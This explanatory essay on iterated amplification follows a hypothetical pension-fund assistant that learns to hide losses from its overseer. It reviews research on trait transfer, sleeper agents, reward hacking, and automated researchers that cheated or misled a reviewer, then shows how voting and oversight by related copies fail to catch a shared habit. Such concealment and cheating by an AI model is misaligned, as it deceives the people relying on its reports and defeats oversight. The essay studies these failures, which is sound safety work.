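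But a perfectly aligned assistant sometimes hides information, and one reason is that it may have no other way to communicate something it knows. Suppose a person is choosing among ten versions of a program and can see which are available. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with the other software, and it can only hide entries in the list. The best assistant hides the versions that will not work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to do this if it can send the person messages freely, but they add that real messages take time to read and that people misunderstand them.

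An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. If the person chooses between two nearly identical computers, the choice reveals little about which type they prefer. The assistant can learn more by making one of them look like a different type. It no longer has this reason to interfere if it and the person can tell each other what they know.

The reason closest to the fund story is human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so a person who reads it values the better setting at 4, the average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more reliably when more is at stake. In their example, a person who values the better setting at u picks it with probability

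e^u / (e^u + 1)

With the summary, the person chooses correctly about 98 percent of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person chooses correctly about 73 percent of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, and earns 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore does slightly better by offering only the summary. By the same reasoning, if H tended to panic and sell sound loans after reading about a default, an assistant whose goal was for the fund to prosper might not mention the default.

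In the mathematical model, the person knows the assistant's policy, meaning what it hides and under what conditions, and so can still form accurate beliefs about how likely each possibility is. For example, a person who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions can infer that the versions left on the list will work. In the case of the fund, H does not know A1's policy, so H takes a missing sentence to mean that there was nothing to report.

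The proofs show that such situations exist, but not how often a trained model would encounter one. They still mean that correcting the ratings, and even giving the assistant exactly the right goal, would not guarantee that H gets full reports.

### From one model to the next

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) examines what could happen when companies hand their research to AI agents. It warns of a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation of agents is more capable than the last and inherits the faults of the agents that built it. The warning rests on argument, but several small experiments have tested whether one model passes a trait to another.

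The most obvious way for a new model to pick up a habit is by imitating its predecessor's reports. Removing suspect reports from the training data may not prevent this, since *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a trait can pass between models even through filtered data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat", although none of this training data mentions cats.

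*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only when both models came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues explain this in terms of the weights, the internal settings that training adjusts. Learning to love cats moves the teacher's weights in a certain direction. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, a small step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs cannot take it further from the teacher's trait, and usually brings it closer.

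The proof covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests the explanation over many steps, on small networks that learn to read handwritten digits. It finds evidence that the pull towards the teacher's trait continues through training and helps cause the transfer. Iterated amplification could easily meet the condition of a shared starting point, since developers may fine-tune successive models from the same pre-trained one.

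Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's size depends on its rank. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student with a rank-32 add-on named wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent without it. The model had named wolves 9 percent of the time before this training.

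These results make secret transfer through unrelated data look like a minor danger for developers who train all of a model's weights. They are less reassuring about the fund, because its assistants write about loans and the habit is in the text itself. A2 can therefore pick it up without any hidden signal.

Training on preferences can also pass on a trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Models trained this way picked up sycophantic agreement from the teacher models used to produce the data, even though the data looked neutral. Unlike Cloud and colleagues, who tried to remove every trace of cats from their data, the researchers did not remove every trace of sycophancy,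 but their data is closer to what developers use.

### Ten generations in a row

Testing whether a habit lasts takes more than one transfer. Vo and colleagues followed one trait through ten generations. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to prefer owls, using 90 examples for each copy. Each copy then continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and a filter kept only the replies made up of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these replies, and it produced the lists for the next generation. At each generation, they asked the model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, repeating each question three times.

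The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Their first students did so in 56 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21 percent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first transfer, the rate halved about every six or seven generations. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would die out or settle at a low level.

Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the models. They measured how far the owl training had shifted the teachers' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a question, and then how much of that shift each student reproduced. By this measure, the tenth generation still had about 57 percent of the teachers' shift. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, but the internal shift was still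 present on every question. When the researchers added these students' shifts to the original model's activations, also without the system prompt, that model mentioned owls in 19 percent of answers. Shifts from a control lineage that started without the owl training had no effect.

A developer who tested only the models' answers, and only without the system prompt, would have concluded that the preference was gone. The fund's developers could make the same mistake if they tested the assistant with practice questions that looked different from H's weekly ones. The internal measurement would be hard to use instead, because it requires the original teachers and knowledge of what to look for.

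The experiment is limited to one harmless trait in one small model, fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers also chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Across eight teachers that all mentioned owls in every answer, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, and students had little to learn from when it was low.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied more worrying traits and left them visible in the training text. The researchers planted in a model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, general misalignment, superstitious optimism and a mystical "bliss", and trained each generation on its predecessor's output. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score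 rose at least 15 points above that of the first model to have it.

When every generation started from a fresh copy of the original model and imitated its predecessor, the traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough training data, the bliss trait persisted for at least 20 cycles. When models imitated free-form documents rather than chat answers, Roe and colleagues saw traits grow stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. They also found a few cases with chat answers, including one for sycophancy, but could not reproduce them reliably. They repeated the sycophancy run ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, and sycophancy increased again in five runs. When they also retrained the first model, it increased in none. When a trait did grow stronger, the writing was usually ruined too, and one model eventually answered almost entirely in emojis.

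Preference training gave a different result when each generation continued from the weights of the last. The training favoured the latest model's answers over the original model's, to imitate a company whose users always prefer the newest version. Traits such as bliss and superstitious optimism grew under a wide range of settings. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter in some runs. The growth almost entirely disappeared when each generation started again from the original model. Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could grow in the same way, because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers, but their preference experiments did not include sycophancy.

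These findings suggest that an unrewarded habit is unlikely to grow through imitation alone and may slowly fade. But in every round, H's ratings reward hiding bad news. The fund's developers would do better to start each assistant from the same original model than to keep training the last one. However, Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions for each trait, so this advantage may not hold in a commercial-scale model.

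In both experiments, the earlier model only supplied data. It did not judge its successor or answer an overseer's questions about it, as A1 does in iterated amplification. No published experiment appears to have tracked a planted fault through several generations of models in which each helped to judge the next. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the decisive step in the fund story, when a copy of A1 tells H that A2's report covers the main points. A human's ratings might remove a fault faster than it would fade through imitation, or the older model's verdicts might preserve it.

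### How rare news disappears by accident

Repeated imitation can also cause models to stop reporting bad news, even if nobody prefers that they omit it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained on the output of earlier models degrade over the generations, losing rare cases first, an effect they called model collapse.

Suppose that one loan report in 1,000 describes a fraud, and that each generation of models trains on 1,000 reports written by the previous one. The probability that a batch contains no fraud is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. A model trained on such a batch writes no reports of fraud, so its successors have none to learn from. Even if every model reproduced the frequencies in its training data perfectly, fraud would disappear from the reports within ten generations about 84 percent of the time. A common event, such as a late payment in one report out of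 ten, would almost certainly survive.

The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data. Roe and colleagues point to later studies, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), which found that mixing real data with synthetic data can prevent collapse. If 100 of each generation's 1,000 reports in the example came from a fresh draw of the original records, fraud that had vanished would have about a 9.5 percent chance of reappearing in each new generation. The gap would then last about ten generations on average instead of forever.

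The size of the benefit from keeping original data is harder to establish. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) redraws the results of an earlier test in which researchers repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small language model, and kept either none or 10 percent of the original data. The runs that kept 10 percent also made ten passes through their training data in each generation instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping original data.

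Keeping old records corrects a sampling accident. It would do less to correct H's ratings, which would still favour reports that leave out the fraud even if the training data contained plenty of examples.

### Training the habit away

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the first well-known attempt to remove a planted fault, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave normally until a certain cue appeared, and then to misbehave. Standard safety training largely failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked misbehaviour could make the problem worse, because models learned to recognise the real cue more precisely. The models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers had planted the fault deliberately.

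Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on ordinary chat questions improved its behaviour in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped more, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also helped, which seems to have kept the model from connecting cheating with bad behaviour in general. Similarly, if the fund's developers trained an assistant to be frank only about loans, it might report frankly on loans but still hide the faults of other models.

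Training can also use a model's own output to correct it. Consistency training takes that output as the standard and teaches the model to give similar answers to different versions of a question, or across several attempts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted four kinds of fault in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, applied seven consistency training methods, and measured each fault before and after.

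The effect depended on the fault. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, decreased in 63 percent of runs. Emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training on, for example, bad financial advice, decreased in 72 percent. Sycophancy decreased in only 25 percent. One method, which makes a model's activations similar for different wordings of a question, cut the rate of reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised that of sycophancy by 19.

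Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking varies from one prompt to the next, so training for consistency tends to remove it, while sycophantic answers follow much the same pattern of validation and praise across prompts, so the same training strengthens them. To check this, they gave a small and a large model identical prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. As a control, they trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without selecting or scoring answers. This reduced reward hacking in 70 percent of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged, which suggests that selecting and scoring the answers is what strengthens sycophancy.

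An assistant that leaves out distressing news however a question is worded has a consistent habit, so it probably resembles the sycophantic models more than the reward-hacking ones. But not all the results count against approval training. Consistency training had almost no average effect on sycophancy in Llama models that had already been trained on human feedback, but raised it by about 20 percentage points in the versions without that training. Africa and Mani therefore recommend dealing with sycophancy before applying consistency methods. They also recommend testing again afterwards, because the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs. The study used artificial faults, relied on other models to judge many of the answers, and did not include models that deliberately conceal a fault.

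The most encouraging evidence that bad habits can be removed comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of fault in smaller open models, including sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty. Five copies worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the scores and tried again.

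For each fault, the researchers used three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score each method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

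Models treated with the top-ranked methods did better than the untreated model on all ten faults, on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always appeared in open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Repairs developed on only one benchmark did not generalise. For comparison, 28 people with AI safety research experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The automated researchers overtook the best human proposal for each fault after 6.4 hours on average, but the people could not test and revise their ideas.

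The repairs reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In two runs with the complete setup on sycophancy, the best methods closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In iterated amplification the improvements would have to survive it, because each repaired model helps train the next.

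One of their experiments comes close to repair across generations. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by a standard index and had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent. A somewhat weaker model can therefore remove faults from a stronger one, at least when people have specified the faults and an automated test measures the result.

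Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and reported no methods from those attempts. In most of the 39, an automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. That reviewer was also Opus 4.8, as was the model that confirmed suspected cheating after each run. If Opus 4.8 tends to overlook some kind of cheating, the count of 39 may be too low.

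The first way such repair could fail, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the fault is unknown, because without a benchmark the automated researchers have nothing to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that when research tasks are hard to supervise, human approval does not show that the work is correct, so people cannot simply use their approval as the missing benchmark. If H compared a report with the bank's ledger and found the missing 60 million, the developers could build a benchmark from such cases, and an automated researcher might greatly reduce the habit within days. Until then, H's approval is the only score available, and H gives a 5 to reports that leave out the losses.

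## Whether comparing many copies would expose the fault

H can compare answers without a benchmark. If five copies of A1 review the same report and one mentions a missed payment, H knows something needs checking. Christiano proposed a check of this kind in 2016, called reliability amplification, in which several copies of a model work on the same subquestion and a procedure combines their answers into one that is right more often than a single copy's. He thought iterated amplification would need it because a task that depends on many copies can fail when any one of them does.

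### Majority voting

The simplest procedure is a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability a, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong when two or three of the copies are:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

With a at 10 percent, this comes to 2.8 percent. A majority of five is wrong about 0.9 percent of the time.

The vote itself can also go wrong. Evans and Schulman (2003) discuss a limit that John von Neumann found when he studied how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. If the voting step gives the wrong result with probability ε, the error of the whole becomes

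(1 − ε)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + ε((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²)

Once ε reaches one in six, the output is worse than a single copy's for every a below one half. The more accurate the copies are, the smaller ε must be for voting to help. With a at 10 percent, voting stops helping when ε exceeds about 7.6 percent. A person can count five one-word answers with almost no errors. But if the answers are long reports, and another copy of A1 decides whether they agree, ε could be high on the questions that matter.

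Comparing copies to find a fault depends on the copies making independent errors. CeSIA illustrates the idea with three separate instances of one language model that analyse the same patient's symptoms. Running them separately stops one instance from repeating another's slip, but all three have the same weights, so they share anything the model has learned wrongly.

Suppose a habit makes every copy give the same wrong answer to 2 percent of questions, and each copy errs independently on 10 percent of the rest. More copies then remove only the independent errors:

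| Copies voting | Wrong answers without the habit | Wrong answers with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.03% |

No number of copies brings the last column below 2 percent. With eleven copies, nearly 99 percent of the remaining wrong answers come from the habit, and the vote on those questions is unanimous. About 6 percent of all unanimous votes are therefore wrong, compared with about 0.04 percent of split votes. In this example, a unanimous vote deserves less trust than a split one, although H would naturally trust it more.

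Engineers met a related problem in fault-tolerant software, which runs several versions of a program and votes on the output. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) distinguishes agreement from correctness, which matters most when there are few possible outputs. If the only answers are yes and no, any two wrong versions agree automatically. H's question about whether a report leaves out anything important is of this kind. If H asked for the last payment date of each of the ten loans, copies would rarely agree on a wrong answer by accident, but comparing them still wouldn't reveal a date that every copy has learned to leave out.

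### Deliberation, and who draws the fault

Many questions have more than one good answer, so a procedure can't just count identical replies. In Christiano's version, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves every proposal it finds acceptable, and the procedure picks at random from those with the most approvals.

If each copy independently has a small probability ε of being bad, the chance that one of the three is bad is about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would choose the bad copy's a third of the time, so the failure rate would be ε, the same as with one copy. Any improvement has to come from the good copies' ability to recognise a good proposal. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer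 and the failure rate stays at 1 percent. If the bad copy is much cleverer than the others, it will win the argument. Arguing also leaves less time for the problem, so each round of amplification has to add more ability than the deliberation takes away.

He was open about these conditions. The most important one for the pension fund is the assumption that each copy is good or bad independently of the others. A1's habit came from a single training run, so either all its copies have it or none do. Three copies of A1 deliberating over A2's report will readily recognise each other's proposal to call the report complete.

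H could make the draws more independent by training several assistants from different random seeds. This would help expose a habit that training produces only by chance, like the growth in sycophancy that Roe and colleagues could not reproduce reliably. But H's ratings favour smooth reports in every run, so most of the assistants would probably learn to hide bad news.

Christiano also observed that training for approval already protects against random failures in the overseer. If the overseer misjudges 1 percent of actions, the average reward barely changes, and the model still learns to avoid bad actions. On H's scale, an omission that deserves a 1 but gets a 5 in one case out of a hundred averages 1.04, but it averages 5 if every copy of A1 recommends a 5.

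### Looking for the one that disagrees

Comparison works better when H looks for disagreement instead of a majority. In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), one participant suggested that subordinates solve a problem in several different ways and that the system treat any disagreement as a sign of danger.

Majority voting and looking for any exception give very different results when the habit is strong but not perfect. If each copy independently conceals a given loss 90 percent of the time, a majority of three conceals it 97 percent of the time and a majority of five 99 percent, because voting amplifies whatever the copies usually do. But the chance that at least one of twenty copies mentions the loss is 88 percent, and H only has to read that copy's answer to learn of it.

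The exceptions include false alarms. If a copy wrongly reports an omission in 1 percent of sound reports, twenty copies will raise at least one alarm over 18 percent of them. Somebody then has to settle each dispute. A copy of A1 would probably reject the lone honest reply, and H would need the bank's ledger to decide. Comparing copies also becomes less effective as the habit gets stronger. If A2 conceals a loss 99.9 percent of the time, there is only a 2 percent chance that any of its twenty copies mentions it.

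H may learn more by giving copies different tasks than by repeating the same question. One copy could write the report, a second could list every payment received this month, and a third could compare this month's interest with last month's. The second and third tasks don't explicitly call for bad news, so a narrow habit might not affect them. A broad habit would still affect them, and the sycophancy in Africa and Mani's study followed much the same pattern whatever the prompt.

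### Smaller pieces

Christiano's companion proposal, security amplification, addresses failures that depend on the input. A model that nearly always behaves well may still fail every time it meets a particular phrase, threat or misleading argument. Voting makes this worse, since all the copies fail together. Security amplification is meant to make such inputs much harder for an attacker to construct, by never letting one copy see the whole input.

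Christiano's example is a model that goes wrong whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". The system gives each word of a message to a separate copy. Other copies learn only that there is a sentence with certain parts, and ask the word-readers about those parts as needed. Together the copies can work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. They also vary their own wording at random, so an attacker can't easily lead them to produce the phrase. Christiano later added that this way of dividing the work cannot succeed on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

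He says that security amplification removes only the weaknesses a model inherits from the human, and he left those introduced by the learning process to other methods. A1's habit of omitting distressing news came from the learning process, because H never wanted A1 to omit anything. The habit also needs no special input to trigger it. A single ledger line, "payment missed, second month running", is distressing enough for a copy that reads only that line to leave it out.

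H could avoid triggering the habit by splitting the task into very small pieces. If one copy reads only the number in row ten of the March column and replies "0", it may not know that the number is bad news. H can then put the numbers together and see the missed payments. This is more or less how H worked with A0 in round one, and it has the same drawback. H must know which cells to ask about and do most of the thinking. As soon as a copy of A1 combines the numbers into a judgement, the habit can affect that judgement.

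Breaking up the input makes each copy more secure, but it can also hide an attack from the system as a whole, which could offset the gain. A commenter in the prize thread, eric_langlois, argued that any version of the scheme flexible enough to answer general questions could probably be made to run an arbitrary program concealed in its input, even though each copy would see only a harmless fragment. Hackers do something similar when they take over a computer by chaining fragments of its own legitimate code. He credited William Saunders with the further point that copies which see less may find it harder to detect malicious inputs.

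Saunders's point concerned malicious inputs, but omissions raise the same difficulty, because nobody can find one by reading only a fragment of a report. Suppose A2's report has a paragraph on each of nine loans, and H gives each paragraph to a copy with the matching page of the ledger. All nine copies truthfully reply that the paragraph agrees with the page, but none of them sees the ledger's tenth page, because no paragraph refers to it. If H instead divides the ledger and asks each of ten copies what the report contains about the loan on its page, the tenth copy will have nothing to quote, and an honest model would reveal the omission. Whether the omission can be found therefore depends on how the task is divided, and in later rounds a copy of the model under suspicion often does the dividing.

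### Rade's argument that hidden errors grow

Luca Rade's 2018 essay *Issues with Iterated Distillation and Amplification* went further, arguing that small hidden errors would ruin the scheme even if all the safeguards worked as intended. Rade also entered the essay in *Prize for probable problems*. It didn't win, and nobody answered it in the thread, though Rade had asked for comments on another site.

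He concedes to his opponents that the human overseers make no mistakes, that the experts needed will give their time, and that reliability amplification and security amplification both work. He also concedes that the copies can't conspire, and that training can prevent a model from behaving well in tests and then turning on its operators. He counts the scheme as a success if the final model is corrigible, even if it often misjudges what people want. He accepts that voting will almost certainly remove any error that a well-behaved copy can identify.

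A chain of premises remains. People's decisions depend on memories that don't appear in the training data, so each round loses some information. H might refuse a loan because H remembers that the owner ruined an earlier company. A1 is given only the file, and may infer that H dislikes the shipping industry. For the same reason, Rade argues, a model can learn from H's example how a corrigible assistant behaves but not the concept that explains the behaviour. Its imitation will be slightly wrong in ways that nobody notices. In the next round, thousands of copies have the error, it appears in many forms, and distillation passes them all on. Voting then keeps each new model close to the previous one's version of good behaviour, while that version drifts away from the original. Rade adds that experts could supply only limited training data, and that the world changes. A model trained to report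 every payment marked "missed" would fail if the bank began to mark them "deferred". Rade presents the failure as requiring all these problems together, and leaves open whether a few of them would be enough.

The argument is strongest on voting. Reliability amplification could work perfectly and still preserve an error, because copies that compare themselves with one another have no access to the standard they have drifted from. The premise about concepts is less convincing now. Rade imagined a model that knows only what it has seen the overseer do, whereas today's language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before being trained to assist, and can explain what candour is. That doesn't make them candid, but training can build on that knowledge.

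The weak step in Rade's argument is the inference that an error passed on by training will also grow. Rade compares the process to a random walk, a path made of many small steps in random directions, and counts thousands of steps in each round because there are thousands of copies. But the copies don't take separate steps. Errors that differ between copies tend to cancel out, or voting removes them. If the copies all make the same error, the next model still has only one error to learn.

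Errors can multiply when copies depend on one another. In CeSIA's example of ten decisions that must all be right, a 1 percent error rate for each decision becomes 9.6 percent for the whole task. If the next model learns to be wrong that often, and its successor's work again depends on ten decisions, the rate reaches 63 percent. But these errors are independent, and Rade has already accepted that voting can remove independent errors. With a shared habit, a longer report is more likely to leave something out because it covers more loans, even if the habit hasn't changed.

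Christiano's training for approval is also a reply, since fresh judgements of each new model can pull it back from an inherited error. In an invented example, each round moves a model's behaviour one unit in a random direction. After 100 rounds without correction, the model will typically be about 10 units from its starting point. If each round also removes a tenth of the accumulated deviation, the typical distance settles at about 2.3 units. Even if every step goes in the same direction, this correction makes the distance level off at 10 units, instead of reaching 100 after 100 rounds.

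Rade anticipates part of this reply. He argues that a human who could verify everything the model produces would gain little from amplification, so there must be some errors the human can't detect. Fresh judgement does nothing to correct those errors. In the pension fund case, H's ratings make the error worse by pushing A2 further towards smooth reports. Rade's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that an invisible error will persist, which is enough for a permanent blind spot, but little reason to expect that it will grow unless something in training rewards it.

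### Models of different origin

If copies fail together because they share the same training, H might bring in a model from another developer. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It compared 71 models from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Models picking among the wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the average pair among 349 models agreed on 42 percent of their joint errors, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more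 often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which allows for the fact that good models agree often simply because both are right. It is

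(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, the measure is about 0.46, where 0 would mean that they agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

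Random guessing is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated models. If an answer key contains errors, accurate models will also agree on answers marked wrong that are in fact right, which could explain part of the trend. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are now well behind the best ones. Neither study measured what models leave out of a report.

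Shared errors also affect models that act as judges. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model in a family to mark the others' answers without an answer key. The judge gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51. Across nine judges, similarity to the judge raised a model's marks even after the researchers controlled for the model's accuracy.

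In a further experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, which resembles a round of iterated amplification. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Some of the improvement came on questions that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong even after training on the true answers. Stronger models trained on the weaker models' answers got 42 percent of these questions right. Goel and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

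In iterated amplification, the overseer's helpers are the models most closely related to the one in training, which is the least favourable arrangement according to these results. A helper from another developer should catch more, and a different base model would also make subliminal learning less likely. How H uses the helpers also matters. Suppose three outside models each independently overlook 60 percent of the omissions that A1 conceals. (The figure is invented, and measures something different from the 60 percent on Helm.) Any one of them exposes 40 percent of the omissions, whereas copies of A1 expose none. A majority vote of the three exposes only 35 percent, while reading every objection exposes 78 percent. If the three always overlook the same omissions, reading every objection exposes 40 percent, no more than one model would.

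The outside models must also stay outside H's training loop. If H fine-tunes them on the fund's ratings to make their reviews read better, they will learn from the same preference for smooth reports that gave A1 its habit. They may already have the habit to some degree, since developers train on similar text and on human approval.

H can measure how much of the habit the outside models have. H takes 200 old reports whose loans have since been settled, deletes one loss from each, and asks A1 and the outside models what is missing. If two models each miss 20 of the losses and only 2 are the same, their errors look independent and the second model adds a great deal, but if 18 are the same, it adds almost nothing.

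## Whether a stronger overseer would catch the fault

Christiano's main argument for the safety of iterated amplification is that H and many copies of A1, working together, should be more capable than A2, and so should be able to see what A2 is doing and why. The argument does not require the copies to disagree with one another.

### The argument by induction

A proof by induction shows that the first case has some property, and that each case passes the property to the next. Here the cases are the rounds of training and the property is trustworthiness. The reasoning in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* comes to this:

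1. A(n) is trustworthy, so it tells H what H would want to know.
2. H with many copies of A(n) is more capable than A(n+1).
3. The team can therefore follow A(n+1)'s reasoning, including its reasons for leaving something out.
4. Since the copies are trustworthy, the team penalises any concealment it finds.
5. A(n+1) learns not to conceal anything, so it is trustworthy too.

For the first case, the FAQ suggests a question-answering system with a lot of knowledge but little time to work out each answer, so that it can't do anything dangerous without H recognising it. Later models have to explain their actions to the team, and the FAQ argues that honesty should be the easiest way to score well, because a false explanation has to agree with everything else the team can check. It acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed, and that getting a model to describe arbitrary reasoning in terms people can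 understand is a major open problem.

In the pension fund story, the first premise is already false in round two. The second and third may still be true, since a copy of A1 can see that A2's report leaves out the 60 million loss. A thousand copies would find the loss faster, but H would be no more likely to hear about it.

A fault persists by the same induction, because copies that conceal bad news will not penalise A(n+1) for concealing it too. If one round produces an untrustworthy model, the argument has no step that restores trustworthiness in later rounds.

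The FAQ's confidence about the early rounds rests on cases of gross misbehaviour. A model needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they would object if it tried to kill or manipulate them, and the FAQ regards major catastrophes as fairly obvious. A missing paragraph about a shipping company is easier to miss, and H gave a high mark to the report that lacked it.

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) separates two difficulties. The recursion problem is how to keep the amplified overseer from misbehaving when the model inside it misbehaves. The oversight problem is how even a well-behaved overseer could turn a bad model into a good one. The fund has the recursion problem, but a more capable overseer helps only with the oversight problem.

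Hubinger requires only that training never produce a model too bad for the recovery procedure to handle. One way to arrange this is to keep an older version that the developers trust and use it as the overseer. Before training has run long enough that a new version could deceive the older one, the older version inspects the versions saved since and looks for the point where unacceptable behaviour began. The developers then retrain from just before that point. If the behaviour persists once it has begun, the overseer can find where it started by binary search, which takes about ten inspections for a thousand saved versions.

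H could have checked for the habit in round one by having copies of A0 examine A1, if A0 was free of it. Checking gets harder in later rounds, because a team of A0 copies may understand A1 but not A5, and any newer helper has the habit.

### What the overseer has to know

An overseer made of honest copies can also fail. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, states the problem formally. Agent A produces an action y, and a more capable agent B, whose goal is U, gives A the reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict any error in it, then A does best by pursuing B's goal. If A can predict an error, it may get more reward by exploiting it. This can happen even when B is smarter than A overall, because B may lack the one fact that A is using.

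Christiano's standard example is plagiarism. B asks A for an original essay, and A copies from one book in a large library. B would recognise the copying at once if it compared the essay with that book, but it has time to read only a few of the books.

The fund could have the same problem. Suppose A2 has learned from thousands of loan histories that borrowers who change auditors twice in a year usually default. It predicts that the shipping company will default but leaves this out of its report. Copies of A1 that haven't learned the pattern can search the report honestly and still find nothing missing.

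In an online discussion of how to design rewards, Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer could not give a low rating to any action it did not understand. Christiano replied that some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a model that could never take them would fall behind its competitors. Further amplification might not help, because by the time the overseer understood one such action, the model would be capable of more sophisticated ones. Training gives a model a great deal of tacit knowledge, and Christiano saw no guarantee that the overseer's explicit reasoning would capture all of it.

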